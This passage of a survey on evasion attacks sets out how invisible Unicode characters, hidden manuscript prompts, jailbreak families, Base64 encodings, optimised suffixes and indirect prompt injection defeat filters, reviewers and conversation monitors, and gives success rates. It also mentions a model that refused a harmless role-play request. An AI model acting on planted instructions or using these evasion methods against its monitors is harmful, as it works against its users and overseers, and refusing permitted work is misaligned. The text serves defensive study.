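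Attacks in the bottom left cell carry a message meant for the main model and hide it from people, who could otherwise block it. Only the filter has any chance of catching these attacks, so an operator who relies on human approval alone has no protection against them. Attacks in the bottom right cell get past both the filter and human reviewers, but they work only if the main model can still make sense of the input. To stop them, the operator can convert every input into a standard form before the filter checks it, or restrict what the main model can do.

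### Why human review fails against invisible attacks

Suppose a filter misses 10 percent of attacks. A reviewer then checks everything the filter has let through and also misses 10 percent. If the two miss attacks independently of each other, the share that gets past both is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or 1 percent. If the reviewer cannot perceive the attacks, the reviewer misses all of them, and the share becomes

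0.1 × 1 = 0.1

or 10 percent, just as if the operator had only the filter. Adding a second, equally careful reviewer would cut the visible attacks that succeed to 0.1 percent, but would leave the invisible ones at 10 percent.

In practice an operator will face a mixture. If a fifth of all attacks are invisible, the overall rate is

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.028

or 2.8 percent. That may look tolerable, but the invisible attacks account for 0.02 of the 0.028, or about seven in every ten successes. Attackers who notice what works will use more of them, and the rate will climb towards 10 percent although neither the filter nor the reviewer has got any worse. A test of the reviewers would not reveal the problem if the tester used only visible attacks, because the reviewers would go on catching nine out of ten.

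Defenders also learn less from invisible attacks. When people report a spam email, the filter's developer gets a labelled example for the next round of training. But someone who asks an assistant to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction gets a strange summary, or a plausible but wrong one, and has no reason to report the page. If the operator also uses reviewers' approvals as training labels, it will train the filter on successful attacks labelled as harmless.

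These problems arise because the reviewer and the model receive different content, so the reviewer's approval is not evidence about the part that only the model received.

### How people perceive altered images

A reviewer can see exactly the same image as the model and still not notice the attack. Researchers usually assumed that changes tuned to fool a neural network do not affect human vision. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*.

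"Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans" (2018) describes a transfer attack on human vision. The researchers could not compute gradients for a brain, so they searched for changes that would fool all of ten image classifiers, each with an added layer that blurs a picture towards its edges, as the eye does. Each participant saw a picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, and had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. In the main test, the changes went up to 32 on a scale of 255 brightness levels, which made them visible on the screen.

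People might make more mistakes just because the changes spoil the picture, so Elsayed and colleagues added a control in which they turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it. The inverted pattern was just as strong but no longer matched the picture. The original pattern made people less accurate than the inverted one for 22 of the 35 who judged cats and dogs, 16 of the 24 who judged spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who judged broccoli and cabbage. In another test, with slightly larger changes of up to 40 levels, people had to choose between two labels that were both wrong. For example, they might have to answer "cat" or "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane with changes that pushed classifiers towards "dog". In all three groups, people chose the targeted label more often than chance would explain.

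The changes influenced people, but only under conditions unlike those of most human review. The same pictures generally did not fool people who had unlimited time to look.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) examined longer viewing in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Their first experiment has the same number of participants as the 2018 study, both overall and in each group, so it probably uses the same data and should not count as a replication. In a version without a time limit, 50 people judged images of cats and dogs, with an error rate of 13.5 percent for the tuned changes and 8.9 percent for the control. They concede that part of the effect may come from changes that cover up important details.

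Their later experiments used much smaller changes, between 2 and 16 brightness levels, and nearly 400 people each. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture side by side, with no time limit, and had to say which looked more like something else, such as which version of an omelette looked more like a cat. With changes of only 2 levels, people's choices matched the classifiers' prediction 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The choices of a neural network that had played no part in making the pictures matched it 85.3 percent of the time.

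The 2-point difference is statistically reliable, but it has little bearing on whether a reviewer would let an attack through. When participants had to classify one altered picture at a time, they made relatively few errors even with the largest changes, and they still saw an omelette as an omelette. Veerabadran and colleagues worry instead that someone might slightly bias very large numbers of viewers, perhaps by making a politician look more trustworthy, but they did not test this. Participants in neither study had to say whether someone had tampered with a picture, which is a reviewer's job. A reviewer who correctly sees a stop sign cannot tell from that alone that a car's software will misread it.

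In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone reported that people could guess how a machine would misread a wide range of images, from collages and television static to photographs, and suggested that people might therefore help defend against attacks. But in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues found that the agreement between people and machines was weak and varied greatly between participants and between images. Some of it came from educated guesses, because participants had only a few labels to choose from and could go by colour. When the experimenters controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance. On this evidence, operators can't rely on reviewers to spot a dangerous image by intuition.

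### Characters that people cannot see

Letters, unlike pixels, cannot be changed slightly, and early attacks on text used misspellings and paraphrases that readers could notice. *Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) cites reading research suggesting that jumbled letters inside a word may not affect people's understanding, but a careful reviewer would still notice something odd.

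Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied attacks on text that a careful reviewer would not see either. Computers store text as numbers, and a standard called Unicode lays down which number stands for which character. The reader sees only the shapes that the software draws from those numbers. Boucher and colleagues describe four ways in which different numbers can produce the same or nearly the same text on screen:

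- Invisible characters have no shape and take up no space.
- Look-alikes, or homoglyphs, are separate characters that share a shape, such as the Latin and Cyrillic versions of the letter a.
- Reordering characters change the order in which the screen displays text. They exist because people mix scripts that run in opposite directions, as when an Arabic newspaper quotes an English phrase.
- Deletion characters remove their neighbours from the display but leave them in the stored text.

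In one example, the screen shows a request to send money to account 1234, but a translation program reads the characters in their stored order and produces a French sentence about account 4321. In another, a toxicity classifier's score for an insult falls from 96.8 to 8.2 percent, although the insult looks the same to the person it targets.

Boucher and colleagues tested eight models, three of them commercial services, on tasks such as translation and detecting toxic content. They made at most five changes to each text and had no access to the models' internals. Every model was vulnerable to at least three of the four methods. Most of the exceptions involved invisible characters, which had no effect on some classifiers, probably because the preprocessor removed them.

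Withholding confidence scores made almost no difference to the attackers' success. One of the models judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Attackers got the answer they wanted from it up to 80.0 percent of the time when they could see its scores, and 79.6 percent when they could see only its verdict. A third of the answers they aimed for were correct anyway, so the attack was not responsible for all of these. Hiding scores may slow an attacker who needs many small steps, but here a handful of changes was enough.

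These attacks are also relevant to the doubt about whether real attackers bother with machine learning. Criminals had been using hidden characters for years without computing any gradients. Boucher and colleagues mention a 2018 discussion among spam filter developers who had found invisible characters in blackmail emails. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a 2018 phishing campaign that got past the security checks in Microsoft's Office 365 by putting such characters in malicious web addresses.

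The 2021 results are too old to show how well today's language models handle look-alike characters. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that the most popular models can now recognise many look-alikes and work out the intended character. However, most of these models could not read one variant of the digit 7 that people could read easily. The ability to decipher disguised text may also help an attacker, because the main model may act on a request that a simpler filter could not read.

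### Hidden instructions in research manuscripts

Attempts to hide instructions from human readers were discovered in scientific manuscripts in the summer of 2025. Some researchers who review manuscripts for journals and conferences now give them to a language model. Lin, in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), identified 18 manuscripts on a public server that contained instructions to such a model in white or microscopic text. Some of the instructions asked for a positive review, and others gave a detailed framework for the evaluation. Lin notes that authors could include the instructions during review and remove them before publication, so a search of published papers would miss them.

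The hidden text is aimed at reviewers who do not read closely. It does not affect a reviewer who reads the manuscript and writes the review without a language model, whether or not they notice it. A reviewer who pastes the document into a chatbot and then glances over the page to check the result will see nothing wrong with the page.

Hidden text is not always an attack. Lin mentions hidden requests to include odd words in an essay, which are meant to catch people who have a machine write it. An author could claim to have set a similar trap for lazy reviewers. But that excuse is hard to accept for a request for praise, because the author benefits from it even if it catches nobody.

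The evidence that these hidden instructions work is mixed. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of one that asked for a positive review without any criticism. The language model included criticism anyway. Its review was positive, but it also rated the paper very highly without the hidden text, so the positive review does not show that the instruction worked. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), however, cites controlled studies in which hidden instructions raised ratings and reduced the number of weaknesses that several reviewing systems reported. The crude instructions found in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what a better attack could do, and the 18 manuscripts are stronger evidence of intent to manipulate reviews than of damage.

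### Giving the reviewer and the model the same content

The most direct defence is to normalise the text, or convert it to a standard form, before it reaches the filter or the model. Software can remove invisible characters, replace look-alikes with the ordinary letters they resemble, and carry out deletions encoded in the text. It can also rearrange the stored text to match the order on screen. Boucher and colleagues describe this reordering as a more general solution than removing the ordering characters, and one that also works in applications without a graphical interface. Look-alikes are the hardest to handle because there is no easy way to list every pair of Unicode characters that might look alike in some font. Unicode had 143,859 characters in 2021.

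An operator also has to normalise the text before the filter checks it. If the filter checks the original text but the main model receives the normalised version, the filter may pass an input that becomes readable only after normalisation. Normalisation does not affect an instruction written in white letters, since its characters are ordinary. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends combining normalisation with filters that assess meaning, more robust models, and controls on the actions that follow from a model's output.

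Another approach is to give the model only what a person could see. Software draws the text as an image, then uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read it back. Boucher and colleagues tried this on a translation model, with 500 attacks of each type. OCR stopped every attack that used invisible, reordering or deletion characters, and most of those that used look-alikes. However, it sometimes misread ordinary text, which lowered the standard measure of translation quality by 6.2 percent without any attack. An operator might accept those errors in a moderation filter, but probably not in a system that handles contracts or account numbers.

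Operators who can't accept it may instead extract the text from the file as usual, run OCR on the drawn page, and compare the results. If the extracted text contains a sentence that is missing from the page, someone may have hidden it. This comparison should catch white text, but it will also produce false alarms, because many files contain text that is meant to stay off the page, such as descriptions of pictures for blind readers. It can also miss attacks. If the software draws the page at high resolution, OCR may read microscopic letters that no person would notice, and the two versions will then agree.

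A simpler option is to show the reviewer exactly what the model receives, with any unusual characters marked. According to the online database PromptRiskDB, the code-hosting service GitHub now displays a warning when a file contains hidden Unicode text. In the example with the 10 percent error rates, showing reviewers the model's input could bring the share of successful attacks back from 10 percent to 1 percent, but only if they check raw text as thoroughly as a formatted page. They may well not, because extracted text is long and ugly, and a reviewer who has to compare it with the original document will soon start to skim. It is best to show only the differences and let reviewers open the full text when they want it.

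Reviewers should see the version of an image that reaches the model, since a picture can look different after software shrinks it. This does not help against finely tuned pixel changes, which work because human vision and the model respond differently to the same picture. Comparing a rendered page with its extracted text has the same limit, because it can only find differences in content.

An operator can also track provenance by recording where each piece of content came from and keeping that record attached as the content moves through the system. The operator can then apply stricter rules to text from strangers without having to detect manipulation. For example, the system could refuse to send any email prompted by text on a web page. The record is easily lost when one model summarises a document and another receives only the summary. Even an accurate record doesn't show that the source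 is honest, since the manuscripts with hidden instructions did come from the people named on them.

### Wording that needs no disguise

None of these defences stops an attacker who influences the model through ordinary, visible wording. There are no strange characters to normalise, the extracted text matches the page, the reviewer sees everything the model receives, and the source may be genuine. BSI's gaming-app datasheet came close to this, but anyone who read as far as the planted sentence would have recognised it as an instruction to a machine, whereas subtler wording may contain no recognisable instruction.

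*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes such a shift in scientific publishing, from hidden commands to changes in presentation that look like normal editing. In one study it cites, researchers rewrote papers without changing the scientific content, and AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. In another, AI systems wrote manuscripts with no real experiments behind them, and AI reviewers rated some of these favourably.

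It is unclear whether such rewriting should always count as an attack. Authors have long polished their papers to please reviewers, and most journals would encourage them to. It becomes an evasion attack when someone chooses the wording because it raises a model's score, but a reader cannot see that motive from the page. A reviewer who compares the original with the rewritten version might notice a pattern, but usually only the author has both.

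A defender therefore has to check the model's judgement as well as the input. An editor could have the model score several neutral rewrites of the same paper and see how much the scores vary. If rewording alone can move the score by about half a point, a gap of that size between two papers is no reason to accept one and reject the other. The invented experiments are a harder problem, because someone has to check whether the work was done.

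## Mechanisms against language models, 2022 to 2026

A spam filter only labels emails. If an email contains the sentence "Treat this message as harmless", the filter scores those words like any others. But the chatbots that became popular from late 2022 are trained to follow instructions in their input. An attacker can therefore mislead a language model through the meaning of a text, as well as through small changes that a program has calculated.

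### Instructions and data in one stream

Databases had a similar problem long before language models did. Many websites insert a visitor's words into a command written in SQL, a language for querying databases. Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at (2025), gives the example of a name like Fred's Pizza. SQL uses single quotation marks to show where text begins and ends, so the database takes the apostrophe for the end of the name and reads the rest as part of the command. An attacker can use this to run their own commands. The obvious remedy is to mark the apostrophe as an ordinary character, which works because SQL has strict rules for telling commands from text.

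A language model's input has no such rules, since everything in it becomes one sequence of tokens. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that models do not inherently distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted content in that sequence. The markers that BSI suggests putting around outside content are also just tokens, and they help if the model has been trained to respect them. An operator who uses someone else's model can't assume that it has.

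The distinction between instructions and data is also less clear in ordinary language than in SQL. If a user asks an assistant to follow the directions in a colleague's email, the email contains instructions that the assistant should carry out. Whether a sentence is an instruction or data depends on what the user wants, so software can't tell the two apart by looking for particular characters.

### The families of attack

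According to Hussain's *BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, a software company's blog post, BSI's 2025 guide divides mechanisms by the kind of text they use. Some use coherent text, made up of correct sentences that push the model out of its role, and others use incoherent strings that people cannot make sense of.

| Family | BSI's name for it | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
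| Override | Naive attack and context-ignoring attack (coherent) | States a new instruction outright, or tells the model to disregard its earlier ones |
| Role and context framing | Role play attack (coherent) | Supplies a character or situation in which the forbidden answer seems appropriate |
| Spreading over turns | Multi-turn manipulation (coherent) | Divides a request among several messages, or moves towards it gradually |
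| Encoding or change of language | Obfuscation attack (incoherent) | Puts the request into a form that the model can read but its safeguards do not recognise |
| Machine-optimised string | Adversarial suffix attack (incoherent) | Adds a string that a program has found by trial and calculation |

BSI's incoherent group also includes escape character attacks, which use characters that software treats as formatting or as a boundary between texts, as it can with the apostrophe in "Fred's Pizza". BSI classifies hiding text from human readers separately, since an attacker can hide any of these attacks.

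The division into coherent and incoherent text works less well for translation. A forbidden request in a little-used language is coherent to anyone who speaks it, but it gets past the safeguards the same way an encoding does. The table therefore puts encodings and changes of language in one family, although BSI's label fits only the encodings.

Machine-optimised strings are the language-model attacks most similar to the image attacks of the 2010s. Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known method, GCG, in 2023. It uses a model's gradients to search for a suffix that makes the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. These suffixes often transfer to other models, as adversarial images do. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) credits GCG with showing that one such string can work across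 different requests and models.

### Two causes of failed safety training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails to stop jailbreaks. The first is competing objectives. A developer trains a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these objectives conflict. For example, the prompt may tell the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. Following that instruction looks harmless, but once the model has done so, a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation in ordinary text.

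Wei and colleagues traced the conflict to the formula used in training. They cited InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4 built. In simplified form, the developer looks for the model that maximises

(reward based on human ratings) − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text)

where β and γ set how much the second and third terms count. Safety enters through the first term, and training trades it off against the other two. A larger model trained with the same formula will face the same trade-off.

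The second cause is mismatched generalisation. A model first learns from a very wide range of text, but its safety training uses far fewer and more uniform examples, so it can have abilities that the safety training never covered. For example, GPT-4 could read Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, but it had probably seen few harmful requests in that form and had not learned to refuse them.

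Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by trying about 30 kinds of prompt on 32 harmful requests, taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of their own models. The table shows how often two models of the time answered these requests.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Prescribes the opening of the reply | 22% | 0% |
| Rules out the usual wording of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
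| Uses Base64 for request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| Combines these three methods | 56% | 66% |

Two variations support the first cause by showing that the particular instructions mattered, not just the presence of extra text. When the prescribed opening was only a greeting, GPT-4's rate dropped from 22 to 6 percent. When the rules invited a refusal instead of preventing one, neither model answered any requests.

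The last row needs some care. If the three methods succeeded independently, an attacker who tried them one after another would get at least one answer from GPT-4 on about

1 − 0.78 × 0.75 × 0.66 = 0.61

or 61 percent of requests, slightly more than the combined prompt achieved. For Claude the same sum gives 48 percent, well below the 66 percent that the combination reached. So combining methods saved the attacker effort on both models, but only on Claude did it achieve more than separate attempts would be expected to.

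The tests also showed that greater ability can make a model more vulnerable to one family of attacks and less vulnerable to another. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't understand Base64 and gave a usable answer to only 3 percent of the encoded requests. But one popular role play prompt worked on it 97 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent on GPT-4. Claude v1.3 resisted every role play prompt, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, and refused even a harmless request presented that way. This resistance did little for its overall safety, because at least one of the other attacks worked on each of the 32 requests.

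### What the two causes leave out

Competing objectives explain role and context framing well. A claim that a request serves education or research makes the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to refuse. Mismatched generalisation explains attacks that use encodings or little-used languages. Machine-optimised strings are also unlike anything in safety training, but that alone does not explain why one string works and another equally strange one fails.

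Attacks that spread a request over several turns are harder to classify by mechanism. Wei and colleagues left open how effective such attacks are. Mismatched generalisation could explain them if safety training dealt mostly with single requests, but a gradual build-up of agreement looks more like competing objectives.

Neither cause explains an override that asks for nothing harmful. The datasheet told language models to praise a gaming app, which is a normal task that safety training should not prevent. The model's mistake was following an instruction from someone with no right to give it. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes an account that covers this case by ranking the sources of instructions by priority. Under this account, a prompt injection is a failure to follow that ranking, as is any jailbreak that makes the model act against a higher-ranked instruction.

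The two causes remain a hypothesis, which Wei and colleagues said they could confirm only indirectly because they had no access to the internals of commercial models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the hypothesis prominent but says that researchers still do not understand well enough why safeguards fail. It proposes sorting jailbreaks by the kinds of text in a model's training data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims new support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually. The hypothesis is still useful to defenders because it suggests that more varied safety training should help with encodings but cannot by itself remove a conflict between objectives.

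### Filters that look for improbable text

Machine-optimised strings often look like nonsense, and a filter can measure this with perplexity, which expresses how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × the sum of log *P*(each token, given the tokens before it) )

Perplexity is 20 if the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, and 1,000 if it gives every token a probability of 1 in 1,000. The original perplexity filter used a limit of about 1,000, and nearly 90 percent of the GCG strings in its developers' tests exceeded it.

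Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a version of this filter on fluent attacks. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as forums and code repositories, and ran them on six freely available models. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records, but these cover only 100 distinct attacks, each scored for six models at five settings. The result is unsurprising, because a well-written story has low perplexity whatever it asks for.

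Google had similar results with its Gemini models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity limit worked extremely well against an automated attack that produces unreadable strings, but poorly against one that produces readable text. It also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which are hard to predict even when harmless.

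Attackers can also make their strings more probable. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), a newer search method produced suffixes with a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG. A filter with a perplexity limit of 1,000 stopped most of the GCG attacks but missed the new ones. The new suffixes had no such advantage against a filter that judged the meaning of the model's answer. High perplexity was a by-product of the early search methods, so defenders can't count on future strings to have it.

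SmoothLLM, another defence against machine-optimised strings, adapts the randomised smoothing that researchers had used on images. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. GCG strings are so finely tuned that changing 10 percent of the characters brought their success rate below 1 percent. But a story keeps its meaning despite a few misspellings, and the fluent prompts that Pratap and colleagues had collected had an average success rate of 15.2 percent with SmoothLLM and 13.3 percent with no defence.

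Pratap and colleagues concluded that SmoothLLM can do harm, citing a rise in the attack success rate on Microsoft's Phi-4 from 24 to 38 percent. This 14-point rise is weak evidence that the defence made the model more vulnerable, because the rate also fell by 13 points, from 24 to 11 percent, in their test of the perplexity filter, which had flagged nothing and so can't have caused the fall.

### Decoding before filtering

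Decoding text before it reaches the filter is the natural defence against encodings. Wei and colleagues called for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect, but they didn't test a decoder, so their study doesn't show how much protection decoding adds.

A decoder handles only the encodings its developer has listed. Wei and colleagues asked models to invent a disguise, and GPT-4 produced Spanish with some letters replaced by digits and symbols. A decoder built for either Spanish or letter substitution might have missed the combination. Other disguises, such as replacing a sensitive word with a rare synonym, need no encoding. To catch these, the filter needs roughly the same command of language as the main model, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

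### Checking the whole conversation

Pratap and colleagues tested six models, four of which refused all 100 single prompts. When the researchers split requests across four turns, every model complied with some, at rates from 5 percent for OLMo to 75.7 percent for DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek's model had refused all the single prompts, so testing only with those would have missed this weakness.

These attacks succeeded in spite of a monitor that followed each conversation. The monitor gives every message a score ℓ, which is positive if the message looks more like harmful traffic than innocent traffic and negative if it looks more innocent. It then keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

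new total = max(0, old total + ℓ)

and stops the conversation when the total reaches a limit. Suppose the limit is 3. Four messages that score 1 each will set off the alarm at the third. But if the attacker has divided the request so well that each message scores −0.5, the total is still zero when the last piece arrives. The monitor raised no alarm in 87.9 percent of the conversations in which the attack succeeded.

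Pratap and colleagues chose this rule themselves because the published design they were testing did not specify how to add up the evidence. Their result is evidence against summing separate scores, but much weaker evidence against reading a conversation as a whole. *SpecGuard* (2026) makes a related criticism, that guard models do not consider how the turns follow one another, even when they receive the full history.

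The detector by Hu and colleagues is built to do that. One network condenses each message into a short numerical summary. A second network processes the summaries in order and can refer back to individual words for detail. It can detect, for instance, when a user returns to a subject that the model refused to discuss several turns earlier. On 14,038 test conversations, the detector caught 92.1 percent of the jailbreaks, and 95.9 percent of its alarms were correct. It beat Claude Opus 4.7, the best alternative tested, and had half the false alarm rate on innocent conversations. Hu and colleagues work for Zscaler, a security company, and nobody has yet compared their detector with the running total on the same conversations.

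The second percentage would be much lower in ordinary use, where jailbreaks are rare. If half of the test conversations were jailbreaks, the published figures imply a false alarm on about 3.9 percent of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 real conversations, 100 of them jailbreaks, the detector would catch 92 jailbreaks and raise about 3,900 false alarms. An operator could not block that many users, but could reasonably have the system answer more cautiously or send the flagged conversations to a slower, more careful check.

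The detector also reads only the latest 24 messages, and at most 256 tokens of each. An attacker who knew this could fill the conversation with small talk until the revealing part is no longer among those 24 messages. An alarm is also of little use once the model has supplied most of the pieces. *SpecGuard* mentions a recent system that addresses this by looking for the earliest turn at which the combined answers would become harmful.

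### Training a priority among instructions

The remedy that most directly addresses the cause of overrides is training the model to prioritize instructions by their source. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Wallace and colleagues proposed the first such training in 2024. They ranked instructions on three levels, wrote artificial examples in which the levels conflicted, and trained GPT-3.5 to obey the higher one. Developers have since made this a standard part of training. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes a chain of command among sources, and researchers continue to publish material for this training, including the dataset *IH-Challenge* (2026).

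Assessments of the instruction hierarchy differ. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) reports that the original training made models more robust when instructions conflicted. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites recent evaluations in which the ranking proved brittle in commercial models, which sometimes gave too much weight to the user's request. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* describes three ways a model can fail: it may overlook an instruction, rank it wrongly, or reason correctly and still give an answer that breaks the rule. Better labels on each source might help with ranking errors, but they would not help a model that reasons correctly and then answers wrongly.

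The training also depends on software outside the model. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks in which a tool's output imitates the formatting of a more trusted source. If the surrounding software lets the imitation through, a well-trained model will do more damage than an untrained one, because it has learned to give more weight to text with that formatting. Operators therefore have to prevent outside content from carrying a trusted source's formatting.

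A ranking only determines which of two conflicting instructions the model should follow. In the case of the gaming app, the operator may never have told the assistant how to choose games, and the teenagers asked only for a recommendation, so the planted sentence may not have conflicted with any other instruction. To resist it, the model would have to treat everything in the datasheet as information rather than instructions. *IH-Benchmark* describes this separation of instructions from data as a related but distinct property, which a developer has to train and test for separately.

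### Whether mechanism is a stable axis

All of this advice assumes that a defender can tell which family an attack belongs to, but many attacks belong to several. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes a collection of 537 multi-turn jailbreak conversations written by people. The tactics in them include obfuscation, injection and framing of the request. "Multi-turn" therefore describes how the attacker delivers a request, not how any single message works.

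Combinations also make testing harder. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states that jailbreaks often become more effective when they combine techniques, and recommends testing combinations as well as individual prompts. Five families give 31 possible sets (2⁵ − 1), counting each family alone, so a developer who runs one test per family covers 5 of the 31.

Automated search produces new attacks faster than people can name them. In a 2023 method called PAIR, one language model rewrites a prompt until another model complies, which takes about twenty attempts. More recent systems plan whole conversations. *TRACE* (2026) describes one that trains the attacking model by reinforcement learning, penalising messages that provoke a refusal and rewarding progress towards the forbidden subject. Such a search is not limited to one family of attacks, and its results may not resemble anything in a published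 list. According to Deutscher Präventionstag, BSI warns that evasion attacks will probably develop as quickly as language models do.

The families still help a defender who treats them as properties, several of which one attack can have, and who asks which property each defence relies on. Pratap and colleagues did this by writing down, before looking at their results, what properties an attack must have for each defence to work and what the defence's failure would look like in the data. For example, a perplexity filter works only on improbable text, and a decoder only on encodings it knows. Such a list stays useful longer than a list of attacks, because a new attack only has to be checked for which properties it has.

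It also shows how defences have to work together. Suppose an attacker spreads a request over four messages and writes the third in Base64. A decoder reveals only an innocent-looking fragment, while a conversation-level check that receives the original text misses that fragment. Neither stops the attack alone, so the operator has to pass the decoded message to the conversation-level check along with the other three.

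## Entry point and attacker position, 2023 to 2026

In a 2018 experiment, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign so that software read it as a speed limit sign. The attacker alters an object in the street, whereas most earlier attacks on image classifiers had altered a digital file. The change enters the system through a camera, so the attacker needs no access to the car's computer, and a password on its software would not prevent the attack.

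The entry point in this attack was the camera, and the attacker was a passer-by. The potential victim was the driver, the system's user. Entry point and attacker position didn't matter much with early chatbots, because the text box was usually the only entry point and the user typed into it.

### Attackers who never use the system

Once companies connected chatbots to search engines, mailboxes and code editors, someone other than the user could attack them by placing instructions in content that the system would later read. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this attack and called it indirect prompt injection. Researchers had previously assumed that the person attacking a language model was also the person prompting it. In one test, Greshake, Endres and colleagues put instructions on a web page that were invisible to visitors. Bing Chat, which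 could read whatever page the user had open from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, was influenced by the hidden instructions.

Greshake and colleagues described several ways to deliver such instructions. An attacker can leave them where a system is likely to find them, such as on a website, in a social media post or in a code repository. An attacker can also send them in an email that an assistant will process, or get the user to deliver them, for example by adding them to a passage that the user copies from a website and pastes into a chatbot.

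Greshake and colleagues compared processing text from strangers to running programs written by strangers. The damage depends on what the application can do. A search assistant might recommend a fraudulent website or misrepresent a document. An assistant that both reads and sends email might pass the planted instructions on to the user's contacts, like a computer worm. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing's chatbot and on test applications they had built with GPT-4. These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they would work. BSI published a warning in July 2023, and the title of its English version, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), describes them as an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into applications.

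### The entry points of an agent

A current agent takes in text from many more sources than a search chatbot did. For each source, a defender needs to know who can write to it and whether anyone reads the text before it reaches the model.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | Whether anyone reads it first |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | The user, and anyone whose text the user pastes in | The user, though perhaps not closely |
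| Uploaded file | The file's author and anyone who has edited it | The user may have skimmed it |
| Web page | The site's owner, its advertisers and visitors who post comments | Usually nobody, if the agent opens the page itself |
| Email or calendar invitation | Anyone who knows the address | Often nobody, as the assistant may process it before the recipient opens it |
| Retrieval store (the documents a system searches for its answers) | Employees, and outsiders if the store takes in mail or customer reviews | Whoever approves new documents, if anyone does |
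| Tool output | The tool's operator and anyone whose data the tool returns | Usually nobody |
| Tool description (the text that explains a tool to the model) | The tool's supplier | Perhaps a developer, once, when installing the tool |
| Memory (notes an agent keeps between sessions) | The agent, which may copy in text from any other source | Usually nobody |
| Messages from other agents | The sending agent and, indirectly, anyone whose content it has processed | Usually nobody |

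A trustworthy source can contain text written by outsiders. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that placed attacks only where an outsider could plausibly write. These places included comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes in software projects; advertisements and sidebars on web pages; and message and review fields in tool outputs. An operator who approves a shopping site as a source therefore also approves whatever its customers write in their reviews, unless the software removes the reviews.

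Memory and messages between agents are harder to judge because the record of where the text came from can be lost. An agent may read an instruction on a web page, save it as a note and act on it a week later, when the page no longer exists. OWASP advises operators to log the source of everything an agent writes to memory and to start each new task without state from the last one. These steps make a planted note easier to find and delete, but starting fresh also erases useful information, such as a customer's preferences.

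### Where the attacker stands

A user has permission to use the system and attacks it through ordinary requests. An outside author has no such permission but writes something that the system later reads. Someone on the communication path can alter or forge messages between parts of the system, for example by taking over a server that relays them. A supplier provides something that the operator builds into the system, such as a tool and its description. An insider works for the operator and can write to internal documents or change settings. Suppliers and insiders may also be able to poison the model, but only their attacks through its input count as evasion.

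*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) shows with ten case studies that the most dangerous attacker position depends on the application. An email assistant acts with its user's own access rights, so the user gains nothing by attacking it and the threat comes from people who send mail. Outside authors pose little threat to a furniture shop's chatbot that searches only the company's own documents. Its users are the larger risk, because one of them might try to return someone else's order or get the chatbot to say something embarrassing and publish a screenshot. A booking assistant faces both threats. A customer might ask it for other customers' allergies, and a hotel might write in its own description that assistants should always book it.

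An attacker's position does not determine the entry point. An outside author can use an email, a web page or a passage that the user will paste into the prompt. Attackers in different positions can also use the same entry point, as when a retrieval store contains one document planted by an employee and another planted by a customer.

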